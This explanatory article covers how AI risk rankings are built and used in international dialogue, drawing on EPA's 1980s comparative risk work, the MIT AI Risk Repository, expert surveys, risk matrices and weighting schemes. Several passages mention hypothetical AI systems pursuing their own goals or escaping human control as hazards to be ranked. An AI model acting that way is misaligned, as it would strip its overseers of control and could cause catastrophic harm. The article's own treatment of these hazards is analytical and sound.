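# Ranking the risks of AI for international safety dialogue: how rankings are made, what they show and what governments can do with them

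## What an AI risk ranking is and what it is used for

An AI risk ranking lists the possible harms of artificial intelligence in order of importance. The order may reflect the judgment of experts, a government or the public. Governments and companies use rankings to divide money and staff among problems, to explain why they attend to one danger before another, to find where people disagree, and to choose which dangers to raise with others. Risk ranking grew out of work at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1980s, and several difficulties that AI rankings face today first appeared there.

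A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as criminals using AI to imitate a daughter's voice on the phone and ask her parents for money. A risk is a hazard together with its likelihood and severity, which in this case are how often such calls succeed and how much the victims lose. A risk ranking puts two or more risks in order according to a criterion. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 of a bank's customers loses $5,000 to voice fraud, and one in 50 loses $100 by following bad financial advice from a chatbot. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an average yearly loss per customer of $5 for fraud and $2 for bad advice, so fraud ranks first. If the bank ranks by number of victims instead, bad advice comes first, with 20 times as many. Both orders are correct, but readers need to know the criterion to understand either one.

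### Taxonomies, registers, tiers and thresholds

People often confuse rankings with four other tools. A risk taxonomy divides hazards into categories and puts them in no order. The researchers behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, began with a taxonomy of 24 entries in seven domains. Fraud belongs to the domain of malicious actors and misuse, and overreliance on AI to the domain of human-computer interaction. Nothing in that grouping makes one worse than the other; the order came later, from the experts' ratings. (The taxonomy labels its entries "risks", though most of them are hazards in the strict sense, since their definitions leave out likelihood and say little about severity.)

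A risk register is a government's list of the dangers facing the country, usually rated by likelihood and impact. If AI appears at all, it is listed alongside dangers such as floods and pandemics. A government can therefore place AI fairly low in its register and still hold a firm view on which AI hazard is the worst.

Some laws and standards sort AI systems or uses into classes called risk tiers and attach duties to each tier. Under the European Union's AI Act, a program that screens job applicants and a safety component in an electricity supply can both fall into the high-risk tier. A regulator can apply that tier's duties to both without deciding which could do more harm.

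A threshold is a level of risk that requires action. According to MIT's researchers, most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would require countermeasures. Their experts put 18 of the 24 hazards at or above that level on current trends, so the threshold alone doesn't help a minister decide where to start. A ranking puts the hazards in order but doesn't show whether any of them is serious enough to act on, because one entry always comes first even if all of them are harmless.

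### Where the practice comes from

Congress had written American environmental law one problem at a time, with separate statutes for air, water, toxic chemicals and waste, and nobody had a duty to ask which problem was the largest. In 1986 EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, told his staff to find out, and the result was *Unfinished Business* (1987). A few months later, the head of the agency's policy analysis office explained the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987), and was unusually frank about how much of it was guesswork.

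About 75 career managers and experts, drawn from every EPA program, worked on the comparison for about nine months. They divided the field into 31 problem areas, roughly along the lines of existing programs and laws. Four work groups then ranked the areas, each on one criterion: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. The task force did not combine the four rankings or decide how to weigh a case of cancer against a dead river. It also did not consider how easy a problem was to control, whether people took the risk voluntarily, what benefits came with it, or whether EPA had legal power to act. It rated only the risk that remained under existing controls.

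The data were worse than the participants had hoped. For hazardous air pollutants, they had reasonably good figures on about 30 chemicals and little or nothing on hundreds, possibly thousands, of others. The 30 might have been the most dangerous, which would explain why EPA had studied them first, or they might have accounted for only a small part of the danger. The work groups had to judge which was more likely. Morgenstern describes the outcome as expert opinion rather than objective, quantitative analysis, though he adds that the participants ended up confident in their relative rankings.

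No problem ranked high on all four criteria or low on all four, which is reason enough to be wary of any single list of "top risks". Another finding drew more attention. It came from comparing the experts' ranking with the agency's own effort and with public opinion, as polled by the Roper Organization between 1984 and 1986. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, published the comparison with the polls in EPA Journal (1987), the agency's magazine.

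| Problem | Task force's rating | EPA's effort | Public's order, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High | 1st (as "chemical waste disposal") |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | 6th |
| Pesticide residues on food | High to medium overall | Low | 7th |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | 11th |
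| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | 15th |

EPA's effort matched the public's ranking of risks more closely than its own experts' ranking. This was partly because a dozen or so statutes, each with its own standards, left the agency little room to set priorities across problems, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out. The mismatch with the experts' ranking also did not prove that the money was going to the wrong places. Morgenstern noted that industrial water pollution looked small partly because EPA had spent years controlling it, and a cut might have let it grow again. A ranking of the risks that remain can guide new spending, but it gives little guidance on what to cut. Morgenstern did not make the same argument for hazardous waste, where the risk appeared low even without a long history of spending.

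Allen gave several reasons why experts and the public disagreed. The public had less information, and people tend to overestimate dramatic, well-publicized causes of death and underestimate familiar ones that kill people one at a time. The two groups were also answering different questions. The task force estimated the total harm to the nation, while the public also cared whether a risk was imposed on them and whether there was someone to blame. Allen also suggested that lay people judge from a personal standpoint and experts from that of society, but the polling figures in EPA Journal fit this poorly. Some 76 percent of respondents called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health, so most of the concern seems to have been for other people.

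### What the next study and the critics changed

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists and engineers, to review the work. The board's report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), endorsed comparing risks. It recommended first that the agency target the best opportunities for reducing risk, which are not necessarily the largest risks, and second that it give damage to ecosystems as much weight as damage to human health. The board did not issue a numbered list, but Reilly set out the problems it considered high-risk in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), and hazardous waste sites were not among them. The health problems were outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor air pollution and contaminated drinking water. The ecosystem problems were habitat loss, species loss, the thinning of the ozone layer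 and climate change.

Reilly got the national debate he wanted. Part of it was about the numbers. Finkel and Golding's *Worst Things First?* documents the limits of quantitative risk assessment as a tool for fine policy choices and the strong opposition to relying on it alone. The deeper objection was about who does the ranking. Judging one kind of harm to be worse than another depends on values, and Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* observes that experts on risk have little special expertise in values. Many of the states and cities that later made their own rankings brought in members of the public, industry and environmental groups. Campaigners who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection used the findings of EPA's original report to argue their case.

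Some of the gap between experts and the public may come from how surveys ask the question. *Engaging with comparative risk appraisals* describes a test with 2,065 participants and 12 environmental risks. Participants' answers differed from an earlier expert assessment when they assessed the risks one at a time, but their ranking resembled the experts' when they compared all 12 as a group. Whether this holds for AI is an open question, but it is a reason for caution with polls that ask about a single AI danger and report alarm or indifference.

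### Why different uses need different rankings

The board's shift from large risks to good opportunities can be expressed mathematically. If R(c) is the risk that remains after spending an amount c on a hazard, the size of the risk is R, and the value of spending a little more is −dR/dc, the harm that the next dollar removes. Hammitt draws three hypothetical risks that rank differently on these two measures. In an example with invented numbers, hazard A causes 100 units of harm, and a further million dollars would remove 3 of them. Hazard B causes 60 units, and the million would remove 1. Hazard C causes 20, and the million would remove 8. The order is A, B, C by size, but C, A, B by how much harm the next million dollars would remove.

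A finance ministry would want the second order, which is much harder to produce because someone has to know what each countermeasure costs, how well it works and what new risks it brings. Ranking by size can stand in for it if the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce. Morgenstern suggested a rougher shortcut, which he admitted he had not backed with analysis. He thought the first steps against a large, neglected problem are probably better value for money than further steps against a smaller, well-funded one.

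A ranking meant to explain priorities, or to win agreement to them, has to meet other demands. Hammitt argues that for political agreement, elected representatives, interested groups and ordinary citizens have to help make the ranking, and that its precise order matters less than their acceptance of it. He adds that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on which risk is greater, because they may value the same measure for different reasons. This matters a good deal for diplomacy. A ranking meant to expose disagreement should keep each group's order separate. If EPA had averaged its experts' ranking with the Roper polls, it would have hidden the difference between them, which was the most useful result of the exercise. Rankings can also serve practical coordination. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the survey's researchers,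 says the purpose is to work out who needs to do what differently, and with what sort of coordination.

One consideration in choosing subjects for international talks, besides the size of a risk, is whether a country can deal with it alone. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, ranked high as a health risk in 1987, but a government can reduce it without other countries' cooperation. By contrast, MIT's researchers point out that if only one country regulates AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the world may remain at risk.

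The other consideration is feasibility, the chance that talks make progress. The Science Advisory Board placed ozone loss and climate change in the same high-risk group in 1990. By then governments had signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone, in 1987, and negotiated amendments to it, but they had no climate treaty until 1992. A shared assessment had helped with ozone. According to EPA Journal, scientists from EPA and other countries broadly agreed on the danger, and an EPA risk assessment supported the American negotiators. Diplomats could not have learned from a ranking by importance alone that work on ozone was so much further along than work on climate.

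### Track 1 and Track 2 talks

Diplomats distinguish two channels for such conversations. In Track 1 talks, officials represent their governments and can commit them, so every statement counts as a position. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together experts and former officials, who speak for themselves. They cannot commit their governments, but they can admit doubts, try out ideas and report back what they learn. When a government shares a risk ranking in Track 1, the other side learns something about its policy, and the government will have considered what the ranking reveals. In Track 2, two groups of experts can examine how each ranking was made and look for the assumption behind their disagreement.

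The channels can be hard to tell apart when a serving official speaks at an academic meeting. Morgenstern presented EPA's ranking at a Sino-American conference on environmental law in August 1987. The organizers had invited him to cover both planning and enforcement, but he spoke only on planning, where he thought American experience might be useful to China. He remarked that the two countries might have less to learn from each other about enforcement because their laws were probably so different.

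## Choosing the hazards and scoring their size

Every risk ranking starts from a list, and the choice of what goes on it partly determines the result. EPA could take most of its 31 problem areas from its own programs and laws. There is no comparable body of law for AI, so researchers, companies and governments have written their own lists. These sometimes use the same word for different problems or different words for the same problem.

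### From 1,725 entries to 24 hazards

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 74 of these lists and copied out everything described in them as a risk, which came to 1,725 entries. Their database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, supplied the 24 hazards for the survey of 272 experts. The team found the lists by searching academic databases, asking the people who wrote the documents it had found what else to include, and checking both the works those documents cited and the works that cited them. The first edition, in August 2024, drew on 43 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records three later rounds of additions.

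Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted the entries into a short scheme using a method called best-fit framework synthesis, which they describe in *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier version of the same paper. They picked the existing classification that best suited their material and tried to file every entry under it. When an entry didn't fit, they changed a category, added a new one or rearranged the scheme, and they continued until the scheme could hold the whole database.

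Some of the lists sorted hazards by cause, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", and others by what the danger consists of, such as misuse. The researchers could not map one kind of list onto the other, so they made two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies hazards by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system goes into use. The other sorts hazards by subject into the seven domains and 24 subdomains that the survey used.

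| Domain | Subdomains, in brief |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
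| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The number of entries under a heading doesn't measure the hazard's importance. In the April 2025 edition, which held 1,612 entries, systems that fail for lack of capability or robustness made up 9% of the total and competition between developers about 1%, yet the 272 experts placed competition among the five most severe hazards. The average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest covered 19, so a ministry that borrowed its list from one typical framework would leave two-thirds of the subdomains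 unranked. The repository has a milder form of the same limit, since it contains only dangers that somebody has already written about.

### What makes a good category

The rules for dividing up a field of hazards come from the environmental work that followed EPA's ranking. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that defining categories always involves value choices, which can have important consequences for the ranking. The National Research Council (2009) repeats their criteria in a letter advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how to rank the products it regulates. Categories should be exhaustive, so that nothing relevant is missing, and mutually exclusive, so that no risk appears twice. They should be homogeneous, meaning that the same questions make sense for all of them. They should also match the laws and duties of the organization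 that will use the ranking, and be few enough for people to compare, usually between 15 and 30.

These rules are hard to follow. The FDA's own draft had a manageable 28 categories, but they mostly mirrored the agency's organization chart. Vaccines were one category and "patient cables and lead wires" were another. The committee warned that categories at such different levels of detail could obscure the value of the exercise.

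The AI list passes the test of number but has trouble with two of the other tests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the survey of 272 experts, acknowledges that "cyberattacks and weapons" overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". An AI system that helps someone synthesize a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. The repository's team had assigned each entry to the domain that fitted it best and had never claimed that the domains were mutually exclusive. Overlap would be fine in a library catalogue, but it is a problem in a ranking because two experts with the same fear may record it under different domains, or one expert may record it twice.

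AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer harm, breaks the rule of homogeneity. The severity scale had columns for harm to people and institutions but none for harm to AI systems, so the organizers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than any view of the risk, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main chart. Leaving it out seems right, since a low score from people who couldn't apply the scale isn't evidence that the risk is small.

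### How splitting a category changes the order

Suppose that a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons misuse" at 12% and from "power concentration" at 8%. Weapons misuse leads. An editor then decides that weapons misuse is too broad and divides it into cyber weapons at 5%, biological weapons at 4% and chemical weapons at 3%. Power concentration, still at 8%, now comes first, although nobody on the panel has changed their mind about anything. (The parts add up to exactly 12% only if no two of the catastrophes can both happen. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 11.5%, and the example works just as well.)

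A hazard therefore ranks higher as a single entry than when it is split into several, which gives people a reason to define it to suit the ranking they want. These choices can also be unintentional. A government with separate offices for cyber, biological and chemical weapons would naturally list three hazards, while a government with one counter-proliferation office might list one. If the two exchanged rankings, they would seem to disagree about weapons even though they differed only in how they had organized their ministries.

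No level of detail is neutral, but the ranking's purpose helps to choose one. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop somebody from making a pathogen, but it does nothing to protect a power company's computers, so an official choosing countermeasures needs biological and cyber misuse ranked separately. To decide whether misuse deserves more attention than the concentration of power, the official should compare the two as whole categories. Morgan and colleagues see value in ranking the same field several times with different categories, but they doubt that agencies would have the money or the patience. They suggest that other groups in society might do it instead.

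*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) gives an unusually candid account of how its list of hazards was made. The researchers, who worked at the research organization RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, began with 85 threats and hazards from earlier reviews. They merged related ones, such as several scenarios of biological terrorism, which left 34. They then removed those that did not pose a significant risk to the nation, were not part of the department's strategy, or were another body's responsibility. That left 23, and some of the department's own agencies objected to what was missing. The federal emergency agency argued that the department had a significant role in dealing with drought and wildfire, and the customs agency said the same of counterfeit goods. All three were added to the list. The department's policy office kept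 out the theft of data from private companies, partly because it was unclear what harm resulted. The final list had 28 items, and the researchers note that a different group following the same procedure might have produced a different one.

Differences of this kind make rankings hard to compare. In *Comparative Risk Projects*, Konisky examined the environmental rankings that American public agencies produced, most of which compared problems by their risk to human health, among other criteria. The agencies generally followed a common procedure, but Konisky found that the many differences in design profoundly affected the results. Two governments that exchange AI rankings would benefit from comparing their lists of hazards before they compare the order.

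### Keeping causes apart from harms

Racing between AI developers causes harm only indirectly. A company in a hurry may release a system it hasn't tested properly, and the system may then help someone carry out a cyberattack. If a list of hazards includes both racing and cyberattacks, the damage from that attack can count under both.

RAND's researchers included only events and lasting conditions that do harm. They excluded the effects of hazards and the factors that make hazards worse over time. Illegal fishing could qualify, but the loss of a fishery could not, because it is an effect. The list included floods and hurricanes but not climate change, because climate change acts by altering exposure to them. Racing to develop AI affects AI harms in much the same way as climate change affects floods.

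The MIT taxonomy only partly separates causes from harms. Its causal half records who acted, whether they meant to and when, but has no category for the pressures that made them act. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are therefore in the other half, alongside fraud and environmental damage, and the experts had to rate them all on one scale. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity rating.

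The size of a cause can be estimated without double counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 6% to 10%, and the chance that an AI system escapes human control with catastrophic results from 2% to 5%. Racing then accounts for 4 percentage points of the cyberattack risk and 3 of the loss-of-control risk. Those points are already included in the 10% and the 5%, so governments can't sensibly ask whether racing is worse than cyberattacks. Racing belongs on a second list, which ranks causes by how much they add to the harms on the first. Governments have good reason to want this second list, because a measure that slowed the race would reduce several harms at once.

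### Average harm and the chance of the worst

Once the list is settled, someone has to put a size on each item. AI hazards rarely have one definite outcome, so surveys often give experts a severity scale and ask how likely each step is. Take a scale from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic, and let pᵢ be the probability that the harm reaches level i and goes no higher. Expected severity is the sum of each level times its probability:

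E = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

The other common measure is p₅ alone, the probability of the worst level. The two measures can give opposite results, as these invented figures show.

| | Mass fraud | AI-aided pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (negligible) | 0% | 70% |
| Level 2 | 20% | 5% |
| Level 3 | 60% | 5% |
| Level 4 | 19% | 5% |
| Level 5 (catastrophic) | 1% | 15% |
| **Expected severity** | **3.01** | **1.90** |
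| **Probability of worst level** | **1%** | **15%** |

Fraud is nearly certain to do noticeable damage and very unlikely to do more than that. The pathogen will probably do no damage, but it is 15 times as likely as fraud to end in catastrophe. Fraud therefore ranks first by expected severity, while the pathogen ranks first by the chance of catastrophe.

The two figures conflict partly because expected severity measures the typical case and the other measures the extreme, and partly because the 1 to 5 scale makes every step equally large. A catastrophe therefore counts for only two points more than level 3. The levels could instead stand for plausible sums of money, say nothing for level 1, $1 million for level 2, $50 million for level 3, $5 billion for level 4 and $200 billion for level 5. The expected loss would then be about $3 billion from fraud and about $30 billion from the pathogen,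 so the same probabilities would put the pathogen first on average harm as well. An average of levels is a convenient summary, but it understates disasters, and a score of 3 does not necessarily mean twice as much harm as a score of 1.5.

In the survey of 272 experts, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied at an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, with overlapping margins of error. Saeri and colleagues sensibly published both measures. RAND's researchers similarly reported deaths, injuries and economic damage both as an annual average and as the largest figure for a single episode. A finance ministry can budget for the annual average, but hospital planners have to know how bad one episode could get.

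A ranking depends as much on the time frame as on the measure. The 272 experts estimated harm over the five years to late 2030, so a hazard they all expected to cause enormous damage in 2035, but none before then, would rank at the bottom of their list. A government that ranks risks over 20 years could accept all their estimates and still rank the hazards differently.

### Risk matrices and what is wrong with them

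Many organizations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid that plots bands of likelihood against bands of severity. Users place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's color, usually red, amber or green, gives the hazard's priority. Terrorism analysts, highway builders and climate planners use these matrices, and national and international standards have encouraged their use. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions, so it examines mathematically what they can do.

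A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In a matrix with two bands on each side, likelihood might count as high from 10% upward and loss from $10 billion upward. A hazard with an 11% chance of causing an $11 billion loss is high on both, so it lands in the top cell. A hazard with a 9% chance of causing a $95 billion loss is high only on loss, so it lands one cell lower. Yet its expected loss is about $8.6 billion, roughly seven times the $1.2 billion expected from the hazard in the top cell.

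The example is extreme because both hazards sit close to a line between bands, but the same fault occurs in other cases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a case from Cox in which an American military standard ranks two leaks in the wrong order. Adding bands makes each cell smaller and the worst reversals less severe. It doesn't remove the problem, because hazards in the same band are treated as equal, and the difference between them can outweigh the difference between one band and the next. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten.

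He also proved that recoloring the cells cannot fully fix this. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof for readers without much mathematics. Cox requires only that any hazard in a red cell carry more risk than any hazard in a green one. Every cell in the column for the lowest likelihoods includes likelihoods barely above zero, and a hazard with almost no chance of happening carries almost no risk, however bad it would be. If one of those cells were red, some hazards in green cells would carry more risk than some hazards in it, so no cell in that column can be red. The $95 billion hazard falls in that column, and a designer who colors its cell red to flag it will also flag hazards that carry almost no risk.

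Risk matrices perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones huge. Cox found that they can then do worse than choosing at random. AI hazards plausibly fit this pattern. Fraud and bad advice from chatbots happen every day and do limited harm to each victim, while an engineered pandemic may never happen but could kill millions.

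Defenders answer that this criticism misjudges what matrices are for. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says that matrices get people in a workshop talking, which he thinks is sometimes worth more than the rating itself. He says they also keep the discussion on track, bring some consistency, and let a busy decision-maker see the main points on one page. He accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands. Elsewhere, he grants that the critics' findings are mainly valid within the scope of their studies, but objects that the studies test poorly defined matrices without the information that people feed into them. He compares this to finding a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how patients use the drug. People in a real workshop would presumably notice that the hazard with a 9% chance could cost $95 billion, and would move it up the ranking.

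The officials who fill in a risk matrix would probably put the hazards in the correct order, but a reader who receives only the finished chart can't recover that order. This matters when one government gives its matrix to another, because the receiving officials can't tell which amber cell worried the people who filled it in. Whoever makes the matrix can easily fix this by printing the estimated likelihood and loss beside each hazard, so that readers can multiply the two and rank the hazards themselves.

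### Weights, or how two governments can agree on everything but the order

Multiplying likelihood by loss works as long as all the losses are in the same unit. EPA's task force avoided the problem by keeping its four rankings separate. Anyone who wants a single order has to decide how much one kind of harm counts against another. The usual method is a weighted score. Each hazard gets a value for each kind of harm, each kind of harm gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

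score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose experts from two governments have compared their evidence and agree on every fact. The governments rate three hazards from 0 to 100 on expected deaths, economic loss and political disorder, with likelihood already included in each value.

| Hazard | Deaths | Economic loss | Political disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 40 | 80 | 30 |
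| AI-aided pathogen | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Mass false information | 10 | 30 | 90 |

The government of Northland cares most about deaths, so its weights are 0.6 for deaths, 0.3 for economic loss and 0.1 for disorder. Its score for the pathogen is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 71. Southland has lived through a civil war and fears disorder most, so its weights are 0.2 for deaths, 0.3 for economic loss and 0.5 for disorder.

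| Hazard | Northland's score | Southland's score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided pathogen | 71 | 43 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 51 | 47 |
| Mass false information | 24 | 56 |

The two governments' rankings are exact opposites. More research on pathogens would not bring the governments closer, since they already agree about pathogens. Neither has poor scientists or is hiding something, though an observer who saw only the final lists might think otherwise.

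Two governments can disagree about the greatest danger even if their values are closer than this. If the weight on economic loss stays at 0.3 and the rest moves gradually from disorder to deaths, false information ranks first until the weight on deaths reaches about 0.29, after which the pathogen does. Governments with weights of 0.25 and 0.35 on deaths would therefore put different hazards first. The cyberattack scores between 45 and 52 throughout and never ranks first.

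The scores also show how far apart the hazards are, which the orders do not. Northland's top and bottom hazards are 47 points apart and Southland's only 13, so a small revision of the estimates might change Southland's ranking, while Northland's is firm. *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks*, which describes an exercise at the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that an order alone does not show how large the risks are, relatively or absolutely. The officials in that exercise had no time for formal weighting, which helps explain why it is less common than its logic would justify.

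Weights also depend on the end points of the scales they apply to. Northland's 0.6 means that going from 0 to 100 on its scale for deaths matters twice as much as going from 0 to 100 on its scale for economic loss. If somebody redefines 100 on the scale for deaths as four times as many deaths as before, every value on that scale falls to a quarter of what it was, and the pathogen drops from 90 to 22.5. If Northland doesn't adjust its weights, the pathogen now scores 30.5 overall and the cyberattack 33, so the cyberattack becomes the top risk only because the scale changed. Governments that tell each other their weights therefore also have to say what 100 stands for on each scale.

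Some rankings contain implicit weights, set by how the severity scale groups different harms. On the scale that the 272 experts used, a catastrophe (level 5) could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Putting these at the same level treats them as roughly equal. Saeri and colleagues concede that they may not be, and that lasting authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths. An expert who thought so could still only enter both at level 5. Any severity scale that covers several kinds of harm weights them against each other in this way, so governments that adopt a common scale also adopt its weights.

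RAND's researchers distinguish disagreements about risks by their source. Some arise because people define a hazard differently or believe different facts about it. The researchers think a good procedure should remove as much of this disagreement as it can, so they give everyone the same written summary of each hazard, with its effects described under the same headings. Other disagreements arise because people value different things. The researchers want to keep these, because policymakers should settle them. Several tests of the method they drew on found that it could reduce the first kind of disagreement while still capturing real differences in what people value. For Northland and Southland, the practical lesson is to publish the table of values separately from the weights, so that scientists can handle disputes about the table and politicians can handle disputes about the weights.

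### Modelling the steps that lead to harm

The figures so far come from people who estimated each hazard as a whole. Another method is to break a hazard into the steps that must happen before anyone is harmed, estimate each step, and multiply the estimates. Engineers have long assessed dangerous machinery this way, and some researchers have begun to apply the method to AI.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 groups a year attack a power grid, 10% of them get into the control network, 10% of those cut the power, and an outage costs $2 billion. The expected yearly loss is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $2 billion, or $400 million. If AI tools raise the share who get in from 10% to 20%, the expected loss rises to $800 million, so AI adds $400 million. A rating of "severe" could not have separated the danger AI adds from the danger that already existed. The model also lets a network security specialist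 estimate the break-ins and an economist estimate the cost of an outage, so neither has to guess outside their own field.

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the pathways to harm for six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, sudden and gradual loss of control over AI, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the paper also describes each danger by seven attributes, including whether anyone intends the harm and how far it reaches. Writing out the path to a catastrophe is useful even before anyone estimates its probability, because it gives experts the same scenario to judge. Saeri and colleagues admit that two of their experts may have imagined different routes to the same catastrophe, in which case their probabilities were for different scenarios.

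In their survey, the researchers moved from ratings to probabilities by asking experts how likely each level of harm was for each of the 24 hazards. Others can check the answers against events, but the researchers caution that the answers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey also did not break the hazards into steps, so the figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities does not show which step the experts found most likely.

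How much anyone can quantify depends on the step. There are records of harms that already occur. One of the frameworks in the repository, by Li and colleagues (2025), sorts 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI by the type of harm, how it happened and who suffered it. Another, by Stanley and Lettie (2024), is a similar analysis of 135 incidents involving chatbots. Such collections help to show how harm comes about, but they are a weaker guide to how often it does, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. RAND's researchers had the same difficulty with human trafficking, and a worse one with forms of terrorism that had never occurred, for which they found few or no sources.

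Errors also multiply along with the estimates. In the power-grid example, suppose each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all the errors ran the same way, the true loss could be 81 times larger or smaller than $800 million, anywhere from about $10 million to $65 billion. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a factor of nine is more typical, giving a range from about $90 million to $7 billion. RAND gave a low, a best and a high estimate for every quantity and graded precision by the number of powers of ten between the low and high estimates. Two hazards can be ranked with some confidence if their ranges barely touch, but if the ranges mostly overlap, it is unclear from the model which hazard is larger, whatever the best estimates are.

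An AI system that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe is the hardest case. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no past frequency to use, and the path to one may not follow the steps in the model. Modellers can still state each guess explicitly and separately, so that two people who disagree about the total can find the step they disagree on, although the number for that step has to come from somebody's judgment.

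## Asking experts and combining their answers

When a ranking relies on people's judgment, its organizers choose whom to ask, what those people read first, whether they talk to each other and what feedback they get. The organizers then choose a rule for combining the answers. Any of these choices can change which hazard ranks first.

### Who counts as an expert

No exam or licence makes somebody an expert on AI risk, so an organizer could plausibly invite machine-learning engineers, virologists, security officials or people who study AI safety full time, whose views differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers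 averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement, but two-thirds of it were academics and fewer than one in ten were safety researchers. If the panel had been split evenly between academics and safety researchers with the same opinions, it would have averaged 2.42, on the side of disagreement.

Recruitment can skew a panel further. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so the views of the other 90% are unknown. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had similar trouble, which readers discuss in the comments under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective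 altruists, a movement that takes AI catastrophe very seriously. The figure was 9% for its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, but nobody had tested this.

The format of the question also affects the answers. The institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was, and their estimates were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most of them had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand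 times smaller would matter. Governments comparing probabilities should therefore check that their experts answered the same question in the same format.

### The Delphi method: apart and anonymous

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed early in the Cold War, experts answer separately over several rounds. In the first round, each expert gives an answer and reasons in writing. The organizers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons, without names, and each expert may revise their answer. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

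Saeri and colleagues surveyed their 272 experts in three rounds and chose the method for two reasons. Because answers are anonymous, a famous professor has less sway over the others, and experts feel less pressure to conform. The extra rounds let experts correct answers based on a misread definition, so the disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

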